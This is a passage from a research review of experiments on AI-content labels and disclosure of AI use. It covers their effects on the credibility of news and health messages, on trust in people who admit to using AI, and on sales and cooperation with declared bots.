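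Overlooked labels can't explain the result, because 94.6% of readers in the AI group believed that AI had written the message. The word "expert" might explain part of it, since "expert AI model" sounds more authoritative than "AI-generated." Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that the flattering description could have offset some distrust.

### Losing credibility and still persuading

People can trust a message less and still be persuaded just as much, partly because they can assess an argument for themselves. A reader who learns that a college earns millions from its football team may conclude that the players deserve pay, whoever pointed this out. But an eyewitness post about an explosion persuades readers almost entirely because they believe the writer exists and was there. Labels should therefore weaken eyewitness accounts and personal stories more than arguments from evidence.

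Gallegos and colleagues tested the kind of message that AI labels should hurt least. According to the 2025 version of their paper, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o argue from evidence and expert endorsement. They expect a larger penalty from labelling when AI-written appeals sound more personal and human, but they did not test such appeals.

If a label made a message a tenth less persuasive, the average shift would drop from 9.74 points to about 8.8. An experiment designed to detect a difference of 3 points would usually miss that. A small loss of credibility that carries over only partly into opinion could therefore exist without showing up in a study of this size.

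Readers may also forget where an argument came from. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, tested whether 101 people spontaneously sorted content into AI-written and human-written, and found that they remembered the distinction poorly. If readers remember an argument but forget its label, they may discount it less over time. This is a guess, because none of the studies covered here measured opinions weeks later.

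The evidence that labelled messages lose credibility but keep their influence is thinner than it looks, because it comes from combining two experiments. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, the label did not lower perceived accuracy, so the results can't show whether persuasion survives a loss of credibility. In Wang and colleagues' British experiment, the label did lower perceived accuracy and barely changed support for basic income (0.022 points on a five-point scale). But participants gave their opinions only once, after reading the article, so the results can't show whether it persuaded anyone, and therefore whether there was any persuasion for the label to weaken.

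This is discouraging for anyone hoping that labels will protect the public from AI propaganda, but fairly good news for a health department using AI to draft accurate leaflets.

### True claims and false ones

A fall in average belief is good if people are doubting false claims, but harmful if they are doubting true ones. Lin and Zhang (2026) found in *Visible sources and invisible risks* that an AI label made people believe true posts less and false posts more. They had GPT-4 write eight posts about food safety and disease in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X. Four were accurate, and four repeated rumours that a Chinese fact-checking site had debunked. Each of 433 Chinese participants rated the credibility of all eight on a five-point scale. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red notice at the top: "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI".

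Without the notice, readers rated true posts about 0.8 points more credible than false ones. The notice lowered the credibility of true posts by about 0.21 points and raised that of false posts by about 0.71, so readers no longer rated true posts as more credible. False posts scored slightly higher, but that difference could be due to chance.

Lin and Zhang suggest that an AI label makes rumours presented as fact more credible because people see machines as objective, and makes careful explanations less credible because it removes the sense that a human expert is taking responsibility. They also point to public optimism about AI in China, and their data partly fit this. Among people with more negative attitudes to AI, the label lowered the credibility of true posts more. It raised the credibility of false posts about food safety less, but still raised it.

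Some features of the experiment may have exaggerated the result. Lin and Zhang chose false posts that had scored between 1.5 and 2.5 in a trial run and true posts that had scored above 3.5. If the notice made people less sure of their judgement and moved their ratings towards the middle of the scale, ratings would rise for false posts and fall for true ones even if nobody trusted AI more. Participants also knew in advance that some of the posts were wrong, so they may have treated the notice as a clue. The word "detected" might have suggested that somebody had checked the post. The experiment also used only eight posts, which is a small sample regardless of how many people rated them.

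Other studies have compared labels on true and false material, and none of those below reproduces the rise in belief in false claims. The best known is Altay and Gilardi's 2024 study of news headlines. According to *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), that study found that an AI label lowered a headline's perceived accuracy and people's willingness to share it, whether the headline was true or false.

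*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test with pictures. In it, 1,354 people judged news posts that paired true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated pictures. Labels on the AI pictures reduced belief in the false claims but also made people more hesitant about the true ones. The labels also changed how people judged false claims with unlabelled human-made pictures. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also describe an experiment by Li and Yang with accurate and inaccurate articles, in which labels had no significant effect on perceived accuracy, credibility or sharing.

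| Experiment | Labelled material | Belief in true claims | Belief in false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Zhang | AI-written science posts | Fell | Rose |
| Altay and Gilardi | News headlines | Fell | Fell |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | Posts with AI pictures | Fell | Fell |
| Li and Yang | Articles | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Wittenberg and colleagues | Posts with misleading AI pictures | Not studied | Fell |

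Other studies give some support to the fall in belief for true claims, but only Lin and Zhang found a rise for false ones. That rise could be real in their setting, since no other experiment used the same posts in China. The Social Science Research Council's *The Persuasive Risks of Generative AI Misinformation and the Evidence on Countermeasures* pooled experiments on AI-made misinformation with 33,801 participants. Labels reduced credibility modestly on average, which fits a general fall better than a rise. According to the paper, the effect varied too widely to rely on labels alone, and giving people correct information before they saw the false claim worked more consistently.

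### "Made with AI" and "may mislead"

A label can describe how someone made a picture or warn that the picture may deceive. Wittenberg and colleagues tested both kinds in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-generated picture that fact-checkers or journalists had identified as misleading. Participants reported how likely they were to share, like or comment on the post. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed its claim.

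In the first experiment, a label reading "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, a unit comparable to Cohen's d. A "Manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27, and a "False" label that referred to independent fact-checkers lowered it by 0.23. In the second experiment, a label saying both that AI had generated the picture and that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. Combining the two messages did not strengthen the effect of either one.

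People took "AI-generated" as a hint about truth as well as production. On average, participants said every label, even those that described only how the picture was made, helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the post was true. This inference did no harm here because all the pictures were misleading. But it would produce the unwarranted doubt that Höltervennhoff and colleagues found if people applied it to an honest AI illustration of a true story.

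The plain AI label hardly changed people's willingness to share posts, which fell by 0.04 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.07 in the other. These drops could be due to chance, as could the changes in liking and commenting. The three labels that did not mention AI all reduced willingness to share in the first experiment. Wittenberg and colleagues note that people share posts for reasons other than accuracy. For example, people may share an AI-made picture because it is funny. Altay and Gilardi did find that people were less willing to share AI-labelled headlines, perhaps because a headline's value depends mostly on whether it is true. All these results are based on what people said they would do. Wittenberg and colleagues also warn that their labels were probably easier to see than they would be in a busy feed.

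### Wording and detail

Altay and Gilardi explained their result by suggesting that readers took "AI-generated" to mean AI had written the whole story without human supervision. Readers were equally wary of headlines with that label when a person had written them. If that assumption drives the distrust, a label that describes a smaller role for AI should reduce it. Altay and Gilardi also suggested explicitly labelling harmful AI content, according to The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated*.

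The detailed notices that Prajod and colleagues tested gave this kind of information and still lowered trust, but only in lifestyle articles. Trust in those articles averaged 9.18 out of 15 with the detailed notice and 9.94 with none. Trust in political articles stayed at about 10.6 or 10.7 regardless of the notice. At the end of each session, readers decided whether to subscribe to the fictional outlet. They subscribed 50% of the time with no notice, 44% with a one-line notice and 28% with the detailed one.

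Those percentages come from only 34 people, 18 of whom saw detailed notices, after the researchers excluded six others who missed a notice. Everyone read the articles without notices first, so the comparison with no notice partly reflects whatever else changed during the hour, such as fatigue. This problem affects the comparison between one-line and detailed notices less, because both groups followed the same timetable.

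A much larger project found that detail has the opposite effect. In *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*, Trusting News, an American organisation that helps journalists earn trust, reports three studies conducted with Benjamin Toff of the University of Minnesota and ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland. In an experiment with 3,995 people, confidence in the news organisation was highest when the story carried no label, or one stating that no AI was involved. AI labels lowered confidence, but the loss shrank with each addition to the label, from how the journalists had used AI, to the fact that a person had checked the result, to why they had used it.

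The two results conflict less than they seem to. Trusting News found that a detailed notice did better than a bare one, but still worse than no notice. Prajod and colleagues found that a one-line notice did about as well as no notice, perhaps partly because one of their two short notices disclosed so little. Their detailed notice for heavy AI use said that AI had drafted much of the story and assembled its facts, so the extra detail gave readers reasons for concern as well as reassurance. Trusting News' result deserves more weight on whether detail helps because its sample was far larger, although its stories came from a fictional news organisation.

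The type of AI use may matter too. In the same experiment, trust fell slightly but detectably when journalists had used AI to transcribe interviews or analyse documents. It also fell when AI had written the first draft, but that difference could be due to chance. Readers seem unlikely to mind transcription more than drafting, so the ranking is probably noise. In a second experiment with 2,008 people, which used real articles from USA Today and Swiss Info, trust fell for AI summaries, though this could be due to chance, and hardly fell for AI translation. These notices linked to the outlet's AI policy and appeared under a familiar name, either of which might have helped.

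Trusting News also surveyed the newsrooms' own readers. After seeing a notice on a real story, 42% said they were less likely to trust it and 30% said they were more likely to. This looks worse than the experimental results, but the readers had chosen to click on a survey about AI, which people with strong feelings are more likely to do. They also estimated the change in their own trust, whereas the experiments compared people who saw a notice with people who did not.

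People who knew a lot about how journalism works had the highest confidence in the outlet when there was no label and the lowest when there was one, though extra detail softened their reaction. Labels made no detectable difference to people who knew little about journalism.

The reason an outlet gives for using AI can also change how readers respond. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and Lu on AI-generated news pictures. Readers responded better when the outlet said it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it cited cost or only disclosed the use of AI. Protecting privacy serves someone other than the publisher, but readers still trusted the outlet less than when it used photographs.

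### Labels that readers miss

Many of these averages include people who never noticed the label. *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source* (König, Podszun and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 774 German adults read a short text about diets, supplements or snacks. ChatGPT had written all the texts and a nutritional scientist had checked them. Half the readers saw a line under the text naming ChatGPT as the writer. Trust averaged 5.21 out of 7 with the line and 5.38 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (d = 0.14). The two groups differed even less in interest, understanding, intention to follow the advice and willingness to share.

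In Hedrih's (2026) *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, only about 42% of those who read the labelled text recalled that it had mentioned any source, and about 35% could name AI or ChatGPT as that source. The unchanged ratings therefore may not mean that readers don't mind AI, even though the title suggests it.

Suppose 100 people read a labelled text. The 42 who notice the label each lower their rating by half a point, and the other 58 don't change theirs. The average rating falls by 0.21 points, less than half the drop among those who noticed. Detecting this smaller effect takes nearly six times as many participants as detecting a half-point drop, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size.

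König and colleagues designed their study to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2. With 42% of participants noticing the label, that corresponds to an effect of about d = 0.48 among those who noticed, twice the average penalty that Raj and colleagues found for creative writing. König's study could easily have missed a penalty of ordinary size.

This does not show that there was an effect on trust. When the researchers separated the readers who had noticed the source from the rest, trust still did not differ detectably. Those who noticed were less willing to share the text (3.34 against 3.83 on a seven-point scale), but noticing may not be the reason. People with more education and more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to identify AI as the source, and they may be choosier about what they share anyway. Some readers may also have seen the line and forgotten it before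 they were asked about it.

The useful average depends on the decision. A regulator who wants to know what a small line under an article will do should use the diluted figure, because real readers will miss the line too. A writer wondering how an editor will react to an open admission needs the effect on people who know AI was used. Studies with unmissable labels come closer to measuring that effect, which makes Gallegos and colleagues' result more informative.

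The design of a notice affects how many people see it. In Trusting News' second experiment, more than 80% reported seeing a notice in the sidebar or at the foot of the article, compared with 44% for notices that appeared only when the reader hovered over an icon, and 26% for hover notices on translated stories. Longer notices were also easier to spot. Adding detail may therefore help the people who read it, but also make more people aware of AI use they would otherwise have had no reason to object to.

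Even readers who notice a label may not pass it on. König and colleagues asked their participants to summarise the text in a WhatsApp message to a friend. Of the 569 who wrote one, 17 mentioned AI. About half of the participants had read an unlabelled version, but most of those given a labelled version also left AI out, so their friends would have received the advice with no sign of where it came from.

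## Do people trust someone less who admits to using AI?

People who admit to using AI usually lose some trust, and this can happen even when the audience thinks no worse of their work. McGuire's *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation* describes three experiments and a field survey that compared people who had worked with an AI to people who had worked with another person. Ratings of the work did not reliably differ, but audiences judged the creators who had worked with AI more harshly and thought they had put in less effort. Both groups had help, so a general dislike of shared credit can't explain the difference.

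In four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found that people who use AI at work both expect and receive negative evaluations (*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*). The evaluations concerned competence, effort and motivation, and could affect hiring, according to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*.

The largest set of experiments on admitting AI use is in Schilke and Reimann's *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), which reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Participants judged supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts, designers and investment funds on tasks that ranged from routine emails and job application letters to estimating tax refunds. In every experiment, they trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did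 not.

*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), a University of Arizona news release, reports that students' trust in a professor dropped 16% when they learned that the professor had graded with AI. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its adverts disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer who disclosed it 20% less.

Ober doesn't give the scale behind these percentages, which makes them hard to compare with other results. If participants rated trust from 1 to 7, a fall from 5.0 to 4.2 is 16%. If the same answers were numbered from 0 to 6, the fall would be from 4.0 to 3.2, or 20%. The three percentages are best read as similar, and they don't show that designers lose more trust than professors.

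Glessmer (2025), who blogs about university teaching, reports that students in the grading experiment trusted the professor less when told about AI help than when told about a teaching assistant's help or told nothing. The professor delegated marking in both cases, so students evidently objected to the choice of helper. Glessmer also reports that people trusted a person who used AI even less than an AI doing the same task alone. Distrust of machines can't fully explain this, since adding a person should then have increased trust. Schilke and Reimann instead attribute the loss of trust to reduced legitimacy.

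### Changing how and to whom people disclose

Schilke and Reimann used their last five experiments mainly to check whether the penalty depended on the circumstances of the admission.

They first tried gentler disclosures, which said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed its output. Trust still fell in every case, though not necessarily by the same amount. Trusting News found that, with news stories, extra detail reduced the loss but didn't eliminate it.

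People trusted someone less for disclosing AI use whether the disclosure was compulsory or voluntary. Compulsory disclosure might have reduced the penalty, since a routine form required by an employer is less likely to sound like a confession. Voluntary disclosure might also have reduced it by earning some credit for candour.

The loss of trust also persisted when the audience already knew that AI was involved. In that case an admission adds no new information about the work, so some of the loss probably comes from the act of disclosing. Schilke and Reimann argue that a statement meant to reassure people can draw their attention to a practice and make them wonder whether it is proper. If so, disclosure could still reduce trust once everybody assumes AI use.

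Schilke and Reimann pooled their own experiments and found that only the audience's attitudes clearly changed the trust penalty for disclosing AI use. The penalty was smaller, but did not vanish, among people who liked technology or thought AI accurate. Familiarity with AI and frequent use of it had no such effect. In *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, an article for the Mexican business school EGADE, the two researchers call this a form of hypocrisy, because people criticise others for using AI while using it themselves.

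### Admitting it and getting caught

All of those comparisons set disclosure against undisclosed AI use that nobody discovers. Schilke and Reimann also tested exposure by a third party, such as someone who had run an AI detector, and found that it reduced trust more than the user's own disclosure did. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), an article they wrote for general readers, calls this the steepest decline of all. Neither that article nor the news release gives the size of the gap. Trust was highest when AI use went undiscovered, lower when the user disclosed it and lowest when someone else exposed it, so a person deciding whether to disclose has to guess how likely discovery is.

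When someone else reveals that a person used AI, the extra loss of trust may not be due only to that person's silence. The audience may also suspect wrongdoing simply because someone thought the AI use was worth reporting.

Long et al., in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, found a similar pattern in public health messages. Disclosing AI use preserved the institution's credibility, while revealing it afterwards substantially damaged the source's trustworthiness. Audiences did not suspect AI use in professional-quality messages that did not mention it.

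Accusations of undisclosed AI use can also be mistaken, or at least disputed. In early 2025 the University of Minnesota expelled a PhD student after faculty judged that parts of his exam answers resembled ChatGPT's. The student said he had used AI only to check grammar. Disclosure can't protect people from being accused of AI use that never happened.

### Reputation and denial

A strong reputation might protect people who disclose using AI, because audiences give them the benefit of the doubt, or it might make things worse, because audiences expect originality from them. *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI* (Carnevale, 2026) describes experiments by Joel Carnevale, Anand Benegal and Lynne Vincent that tested both ideas. Participants all heard the same short piece of music, supposedly from a forthcoming video game. Some believed the Academy Award-winning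 composer Hans Zimmer had written it, and others believed a first-year music student had. Half were also told that the composer had worked "in collaboration with AI technology".

Disclosure lowered the reputation of both composers, and audiences thought both less competent. Zimmer's fame helped in one respect, since listeners assumed that he had relied on AI less than the student had. This didn't rescue his reputation. (The real Zimmer has said that he would not use AI to compose, so some fans may have doubted the story or found it out of character.)

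The second experiment used four descriptions of an advertising employee with a strong record of creative work. In the first, the employee used AI for creative tasks, and in the second, only for administrative tasks such as scheduling meetings. In the third, the employee avoided AI, believing that creativity should come from one's own thoughts and experiences. In the fourth, the employee didn't mention AI.

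*AI may boost productivity — but it can hurt a creator's reputation* (2026), a release from Florida International University, reports that disclosing creative use of AI harmed an employee's reputation. Participants were also less keen to work with a colleague who relied on AI. Restricting AI to administrative tasks reduced the reputational harm only slightly. It is odd that using AI for scheduling would hurt a copywriter's reputation, but perhaps any mention of AI leads people to suspect that its use went further.

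Denying AI use earned no more trust than saying nothing. The most likely reason is that participants weren't suspicious of the silent employee. Similarly, Trusting News found that a notice saying a story involved no AI did about as well as no notice. The employee's denial also included an opinion about where creativity should come from, which some participants may have found self-righteous. A plain "I didn't use AI" might do better with an audience that already suspects it.

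### How much of the message AI wrote

Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026), in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, varied how much AI contributed to written messages, which Carnevale and colleagues had not done with music. Each of 547 participants read either a work email or a social media post in which someone called JT praised remote working. The researchers then told each participant either that JT had written it alone, that JT had used an AI tool to refine and present the ideas, or that the AI had written it without JT's help or oversight. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how dependable, honest, reliable, sincere and trustworthy JT seemed. The table shows the averages.

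| Who wrote the message | Work email | Social media post |
|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT with AI help | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI alone | 4.11 | 4.15 |

When AI had written everything, trust in JT fell by about a quarter (a Cohen's d of roughly 1.1). That effect is more than four times the average penalty that Raj and colleagues found for creative writing. But JT was described as having sent out a personal opinion without writing or checking it, which gave readers fair reason to doubt JT's sincerity.

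AI assistance lowered trust by 14% for the social media post and by 3% for the email, though the drop for the email was not statistically significant. Sahebi and colleagues suggest that people expect a post to be personal but see AI in a work email as a productivity tool, as long as a person stays in charge. Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025), in *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, similarly warn that using AI for social tasks, such as writing wedding vows, can harm a person's reputation.

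The email result conflicts with Schilke and Reimann's finding that even proofreading by AI lowers trust. Sample size may partly explain the difference. With 87 to 100 people reading each version, the data are consistent with a fall of up to about 0.4 points, or 8%. The wording may also have helped preserve trust by making clear that the thoughts were JT's own. The researchers, rather than JT, told readers about the AI use, so the experiment measures how people react to known AI use but not how they react to someone admitting it.

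Participants rated the importance of disclosing AI use at 5.40 out of 7. When asked how they would react to someone who disclosed using AI to help write a text, their average answer was 4.17, slightly more favourable than neutral. Sahebi and colleagues call the contrast between these answers and the actual ratings a disclosure paradox. The paradox holds for social media posts. But the question asked about AI help, and participants' prediction was roughly correct for work emails written with AI help.

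Other work also suggests that the penalty depends on what AI contributed. According to USC Marshall, the University of Southern California's business school, Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman showed 1,100 people emails from managers with the AI-written or AI-edited passages highlighted. Employees generally accepted AI help that made messages more professional, but thought managers who used it heavily were less sincere. In *Better Late Than Early*, a set of 12 experiments with 5,272 people, participants judged creators less creative when they used AI's recommendations at the start of their work rather than at the end. People seem to care whether the ideas are the person's own.

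### Machine-learning researchers reading abstracts

The main exception comes from science. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) recruited 69 people with machine-learning expertise, most of whom had or were working towards a doctorate. They read research-paper abstracts in three versions: the original, one edited by an AI model, and one the model had written from the full paper. Half the readers knew which version they were rating. The others had to guess, and were right in 35 of 98 cases, about what chance would produce.

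When readers knew the source, their average trust on a scale from −2 to 2 rose from 0.38 to 0.78 for human-written abstracts and from 0.28 to 0.83 for AI-edited ones. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that transparency also increased trust in abstracts written entirely by AI, but that average rose only from 0.51 to 0.54. They call this an increase because only the second figure was significantly above zero, which doesn't show that the two figures differ. It is safer to conclude that disclosing full AI authorship did no detectable harm to trust, and that labelling an abstract as human work polished by AI may have increased it. When readers saw all three versions with labels, 55% preferred the AI-edited one, while readers who saw them without labels had no clear favourite.

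Readers without labels were asked to spot AI, so the study compared labeling with a situation in which readers were already suspicious. Their comments show them looking for clues, and one blamed AI for the complicated phrasing of a human-written abstract. Labels let readers stop looking and focus on the research. Readers who have no reason to suspect AI would gain less from a label.

The profession's rules may also matter, since some leading computing conferences explicitly allow authors to edit with AI. An author who discloses it can seem to be following good practice, while a manager who does so might seem to have taken a shortcut. About 39% of the readers strongly favoured disclosure, but another 35% liked AI and tended to disagree that authors should always disclose it. The readers rated the abstracts and the research, so their ratings are only indirect evidence about trust in the authors.

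### Colleagues who know each other

Most of these experiments used vignettes, short descriptions of people the participants had never met. The researchers randomly chose which participants read the sentence about AI, so the experiments are good evidence that the sentence itself lowers trust. But that sentence was one of the few things participants knew about the person. A manager who has worked with someone for six years has seen them meet deadlines and admit mistakes, so one remark about ChatGPT may have little effect. Carnevale and colleagues did describe the person as having a good reputation, but reading that someone is reliable is different from having relied on them. The participants also risked nothing by trusting JT.

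Disclosure could also damage trust more when people know each other. A colleague may be hurt to learn that AI wrote a condolence message, while a stranger would not mind.

There is little evidence from continuing relationships, and it is mixed. Sahebi and colleagues cite a 2025 study of professionals collaborating remotely, in which AI-mediated communication reduced trust at first, but being open about it improved satisfaction with negotiations and strengthened working relationships. McGuire's field survey is consistent with the more negative experimental results. The range of nationalities studied is also limited. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026), a study of Denmark and Romania, notes that the disclosure research it cites, including Schilke and Reimann's, relies on American, Dutch and British samples.

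Outside experiments, people choose whom to tell. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, some respondents would disclose to colleagues but not clients, while others felt free to disclose because their company encouraged AI use. One lecturer, by contrast, would not tell colleagues who were "in love with AI" about a failed AI experiment. If people mostly confide in those likely to approve, current workplace disclosures probably reduce trust less than the experiments imply. A rule requiring everyone to disclose to everyone would remove that choice, and its effects might be closer to those in the vignettes.

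## How do people treat advice, service and cooperation from a declared machine?

How people treat a declared machine depends on the task. They often prefer its advice on impersonal questions that they think it answers better than a person would. But they trust its advice about their health less, and in experiments with real money they have bought less from it and cooperated with it less.

### When people prefer a machine's advice

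The meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by Jackson Lu of MIT and seven co-authors, tries to reconcile research on algorithm aversion with research on algorithm appreciation. It pools 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Lu and colleagues argue that people prefer AI only if it seems more capable than a person and the task doesn't seem to need personal treatment. They tested this by having coders rate 93 kinds of decision on both points. People preferred AI by an average d of 0.27 when both conditions held, and preferred humans by an average of 0.50 otherwise.

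The four possible combinations are below, with average effects from the paper's supplement. These averages exclude eight extreme results, so the three negative figures are slightly closer to zero than the headline −0.50.

| AI seems more capable? | Personal treatment seems necessary? | Example | Preference for AI (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Estimating when an artist painted a picture | 0.27 |
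| Yes | Yes | Diagnosing skin cancer | −0.43 |
| No | Yes | Therapy | −0.36 |
| No | No | Running an experiment on human participants | −0.47 |

Dating a painting doesn't require personal attention, and people readily believe that software can compare the painting with thousands of others. AI diagnoses skin cancer at least as well as doctors, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, but patients want someone to consider their particular case. Running an experiment needs little personal attention, but people doubt that AI can do it. With therapy, people probably both want personal attention and doubt AI's ability, although MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) lists it only as a task for which people resist AI.

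Failing both tests is no worse than failing one. If that holds up, making AI better at a personal task won't be enough to win people over. The same tool can also seem personal to one person and impersonal to another. In MIT Sloan's example, a recruiter sees ranking CVs as mechanical, while the applicants see it as personal.

The framework predicts averages better than it predicts single studies. Even for tasks that meet both conditions, the supplement's 80% prediction interval runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so a new study could easily find mild aversion. The studies date from 2022 or earlier, so they reflect what people thought of AI before most had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. Many tasks may now belong in the "more capable" rows.

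People welcome AI for some financial tasks but not others. They readily choose it over human experts to forecast stock trends, according to MIT Sloan (2025). A forecast for a company's shares is the same for everyone who owns them. How much of a pension to put into those shares depends on the saver's age, debts and tolerance for risk, so the framework predicts that people would rather ask a human. One of the pooled studies is called *Robo-investment aversion*, and Schilke and Reimann's investors trusted a firm less when its adverts disclosed AI use.

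### Medical advice under different names

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed participants the same answers to four patients' questions, which were about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. They told some participants that a doctor had written the answers, others that AI had, and the rest that a doctor had worked with AI. Only the last description was true, since ChatGPT had drafted every answer and a doctor had corrected and extended it.

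In the first study, 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities rated the answers. They found advice more reliable (d = 0.28) and more empathetic (d = 0.27) when it was credited to a doctor than when it was credited to AI. On both measures, advice credited to a doctor working with AI was rated no better than advice credited to AI alone. People found the advice equally easy to understand under all three labels.

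A second study, with 1,230 people representative of the British population, found the same pattern. They were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI had been involved, with a d of at least 0.31 for both AI labels, somewhat larger than the average penalty for creative writing.

At the end, participants could save a link to the platform that had supposedly given the advice. About 19% did so when they thought a doctor ran it, 19% when they thought AI did, and 23% when they thought both did. These differences could be due to chance. With 410 people in each group, the study could have failed to detect a drop of about six percentage points for AI. Saving a link may also show curiosity more than an intention to follow a chatbot's advice.

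*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) also found that Americans trusted health advice more under a human's name. The study showed 1,502 adults advice attributed to a nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT, and they found the human nurse's advice the most credible. Whether the advice matched common sense mattered about as much as its source, and sometimes more. For example, one version told someone with chest discomfort to seek emergency care, while another, also accurate, said a heart attack was unlikely and recommended treating acid reflux. People sceptical of medicine saw the AI nurse as more competent, and the human nurse as less competent, than other people did.

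Professionals may have the same bias. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025), licensed mental health clinicians rated psychological advice without being told who had written it. Their guesses about the source were about as accurate as chance, but they gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. This may be partly because they assumed that advice they liked came from an expert.

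### Doctors who use AI

Patients are perhaps more likely to meet AI through their own doctor. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 American adults made-up adverts for family doctors. Willingness to book an appointment averaged 3.61 out of 5 when the advert didn't mention AI, 3.32 when the doctor used it for administration, 3.16 for diagnosis and 3.15 for treatment. Participants also rated the doctors who used AI as less trustworthy (d between 0.26 and 0.32), less competent and less empathetic. Ratings did not differ detectably between the three AI uses.

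People may avoid a doctor who advertises using AI, even if only for paperwork. Carnevale and colleagues found a similar reaction to an advertising employee who used AI only for administrative tasks. The doctor's advert may explain some of the reaction, because a doctor who chooses to advertise AI might seem more enthusiastic about it than one who mentions it during an appointment.

*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) described AI's role in more detail and got a more favourable result. In the first of two German experiments, 489 people imagined visiting an eye doctor. Trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 when AI only highlighted features in the eye images, and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. Participants' willingness to follow the advice did not differ detectably.

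Many participants worried that a tired or hurried doctor would repeat the AI's answer, and some suggested that doctors should make up their minds first. The researchers tested that suggestion in the second experiment, with 570 people. When the doctor looked at the AI's output alongside the images, trust was 0.64 points lower if the AI suggested a diagnosis than if it only highlighted features. When the doctor judged the images first, the gap shrank to about 0.18 and was no longer detectable.

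This suggests that patients object less to a doctor using AI than to one who might defer to it. The participants were mostly students in their twenties, though, and the researchers excluded people who misremembered how the doctor had used AI. A real patient who hears one sentence about software might not notice whether the doctor or the AI assessed the scan first.

### A sales bot that identifies itself

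*Machines versus Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment that is still a striking example of how much disclosure can reduce sales. More than 6,200 customers received a highly structured sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. They were customers of a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a release from the paper's publisher, INFORMS.

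Chatbots that did not identify themselves as bots sold as well as proficient staff and about four times as well as inexperienced staff. When customers learned before the conversation that the caller was a bot, purchase rates fell by more than 79.7%. If undisclosed bots made 100 sales, inexperienced staff would make about 25 from the same number of calls, and disclosed bots about 20.

Customers saw the disclosed bot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent. Disclosure reduced sales less when it came later or when customers had used AI before. Late disclosure probably helps sales because customers have already heard the pitch and formed an opinion of it. For the same reason, it is less useful to a customer who would have hung up on a bot.

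The 79.7% figure dates from 2019 and is a poor forecast for today's bots. The calls followed a script, but a modern voice agent can answer unexpected questions, which might win back some customers who assume a machine knows little. The calls were also unsolicited, and many people look for a reason to end such calls, whereas someone who contacts a help desk at midnight may be glad to get a bot.

### Cooperation over fifty rounds

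Economists study cooperation with simple games played for money. In the best known, the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In one version, each player gets 5 units if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 1 and the defector gets 8. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does (8 instead of 5, or 3 instead of 1), but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

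In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people in the United States and Canada play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same partner. About half played with a person and half with a bot that rewarded cooperation, tended to forgive lapses and punished prolonged defection. The researchers told roughly half of each group the truth about their partner and the other half the opposite, so they could separate the effect of what people were told from the effect of how the partner played.

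People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans. But they cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot, whether or not it was. Bots therefore did better than real humans when they passed as human, but lost that advantage when people knew they were bots. The disclosed bots eventually caught up with humans only because cooperation between humans fell over the 50 rounds.

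Believing that a partner was a bot made no detectable difference to cooperation in the first round. In the second, people began to cooperate less with supposed bots, even those that had just cooperated. The bot's learning may have made things worse. Its expected payoff started at the level for mutual cooperation and fell as people defected, which made it less likely to try for cooperation again. The expected payoff fell further when people knew they were playing with a bot, so their distrust could have helped make it the poor partner they feared.

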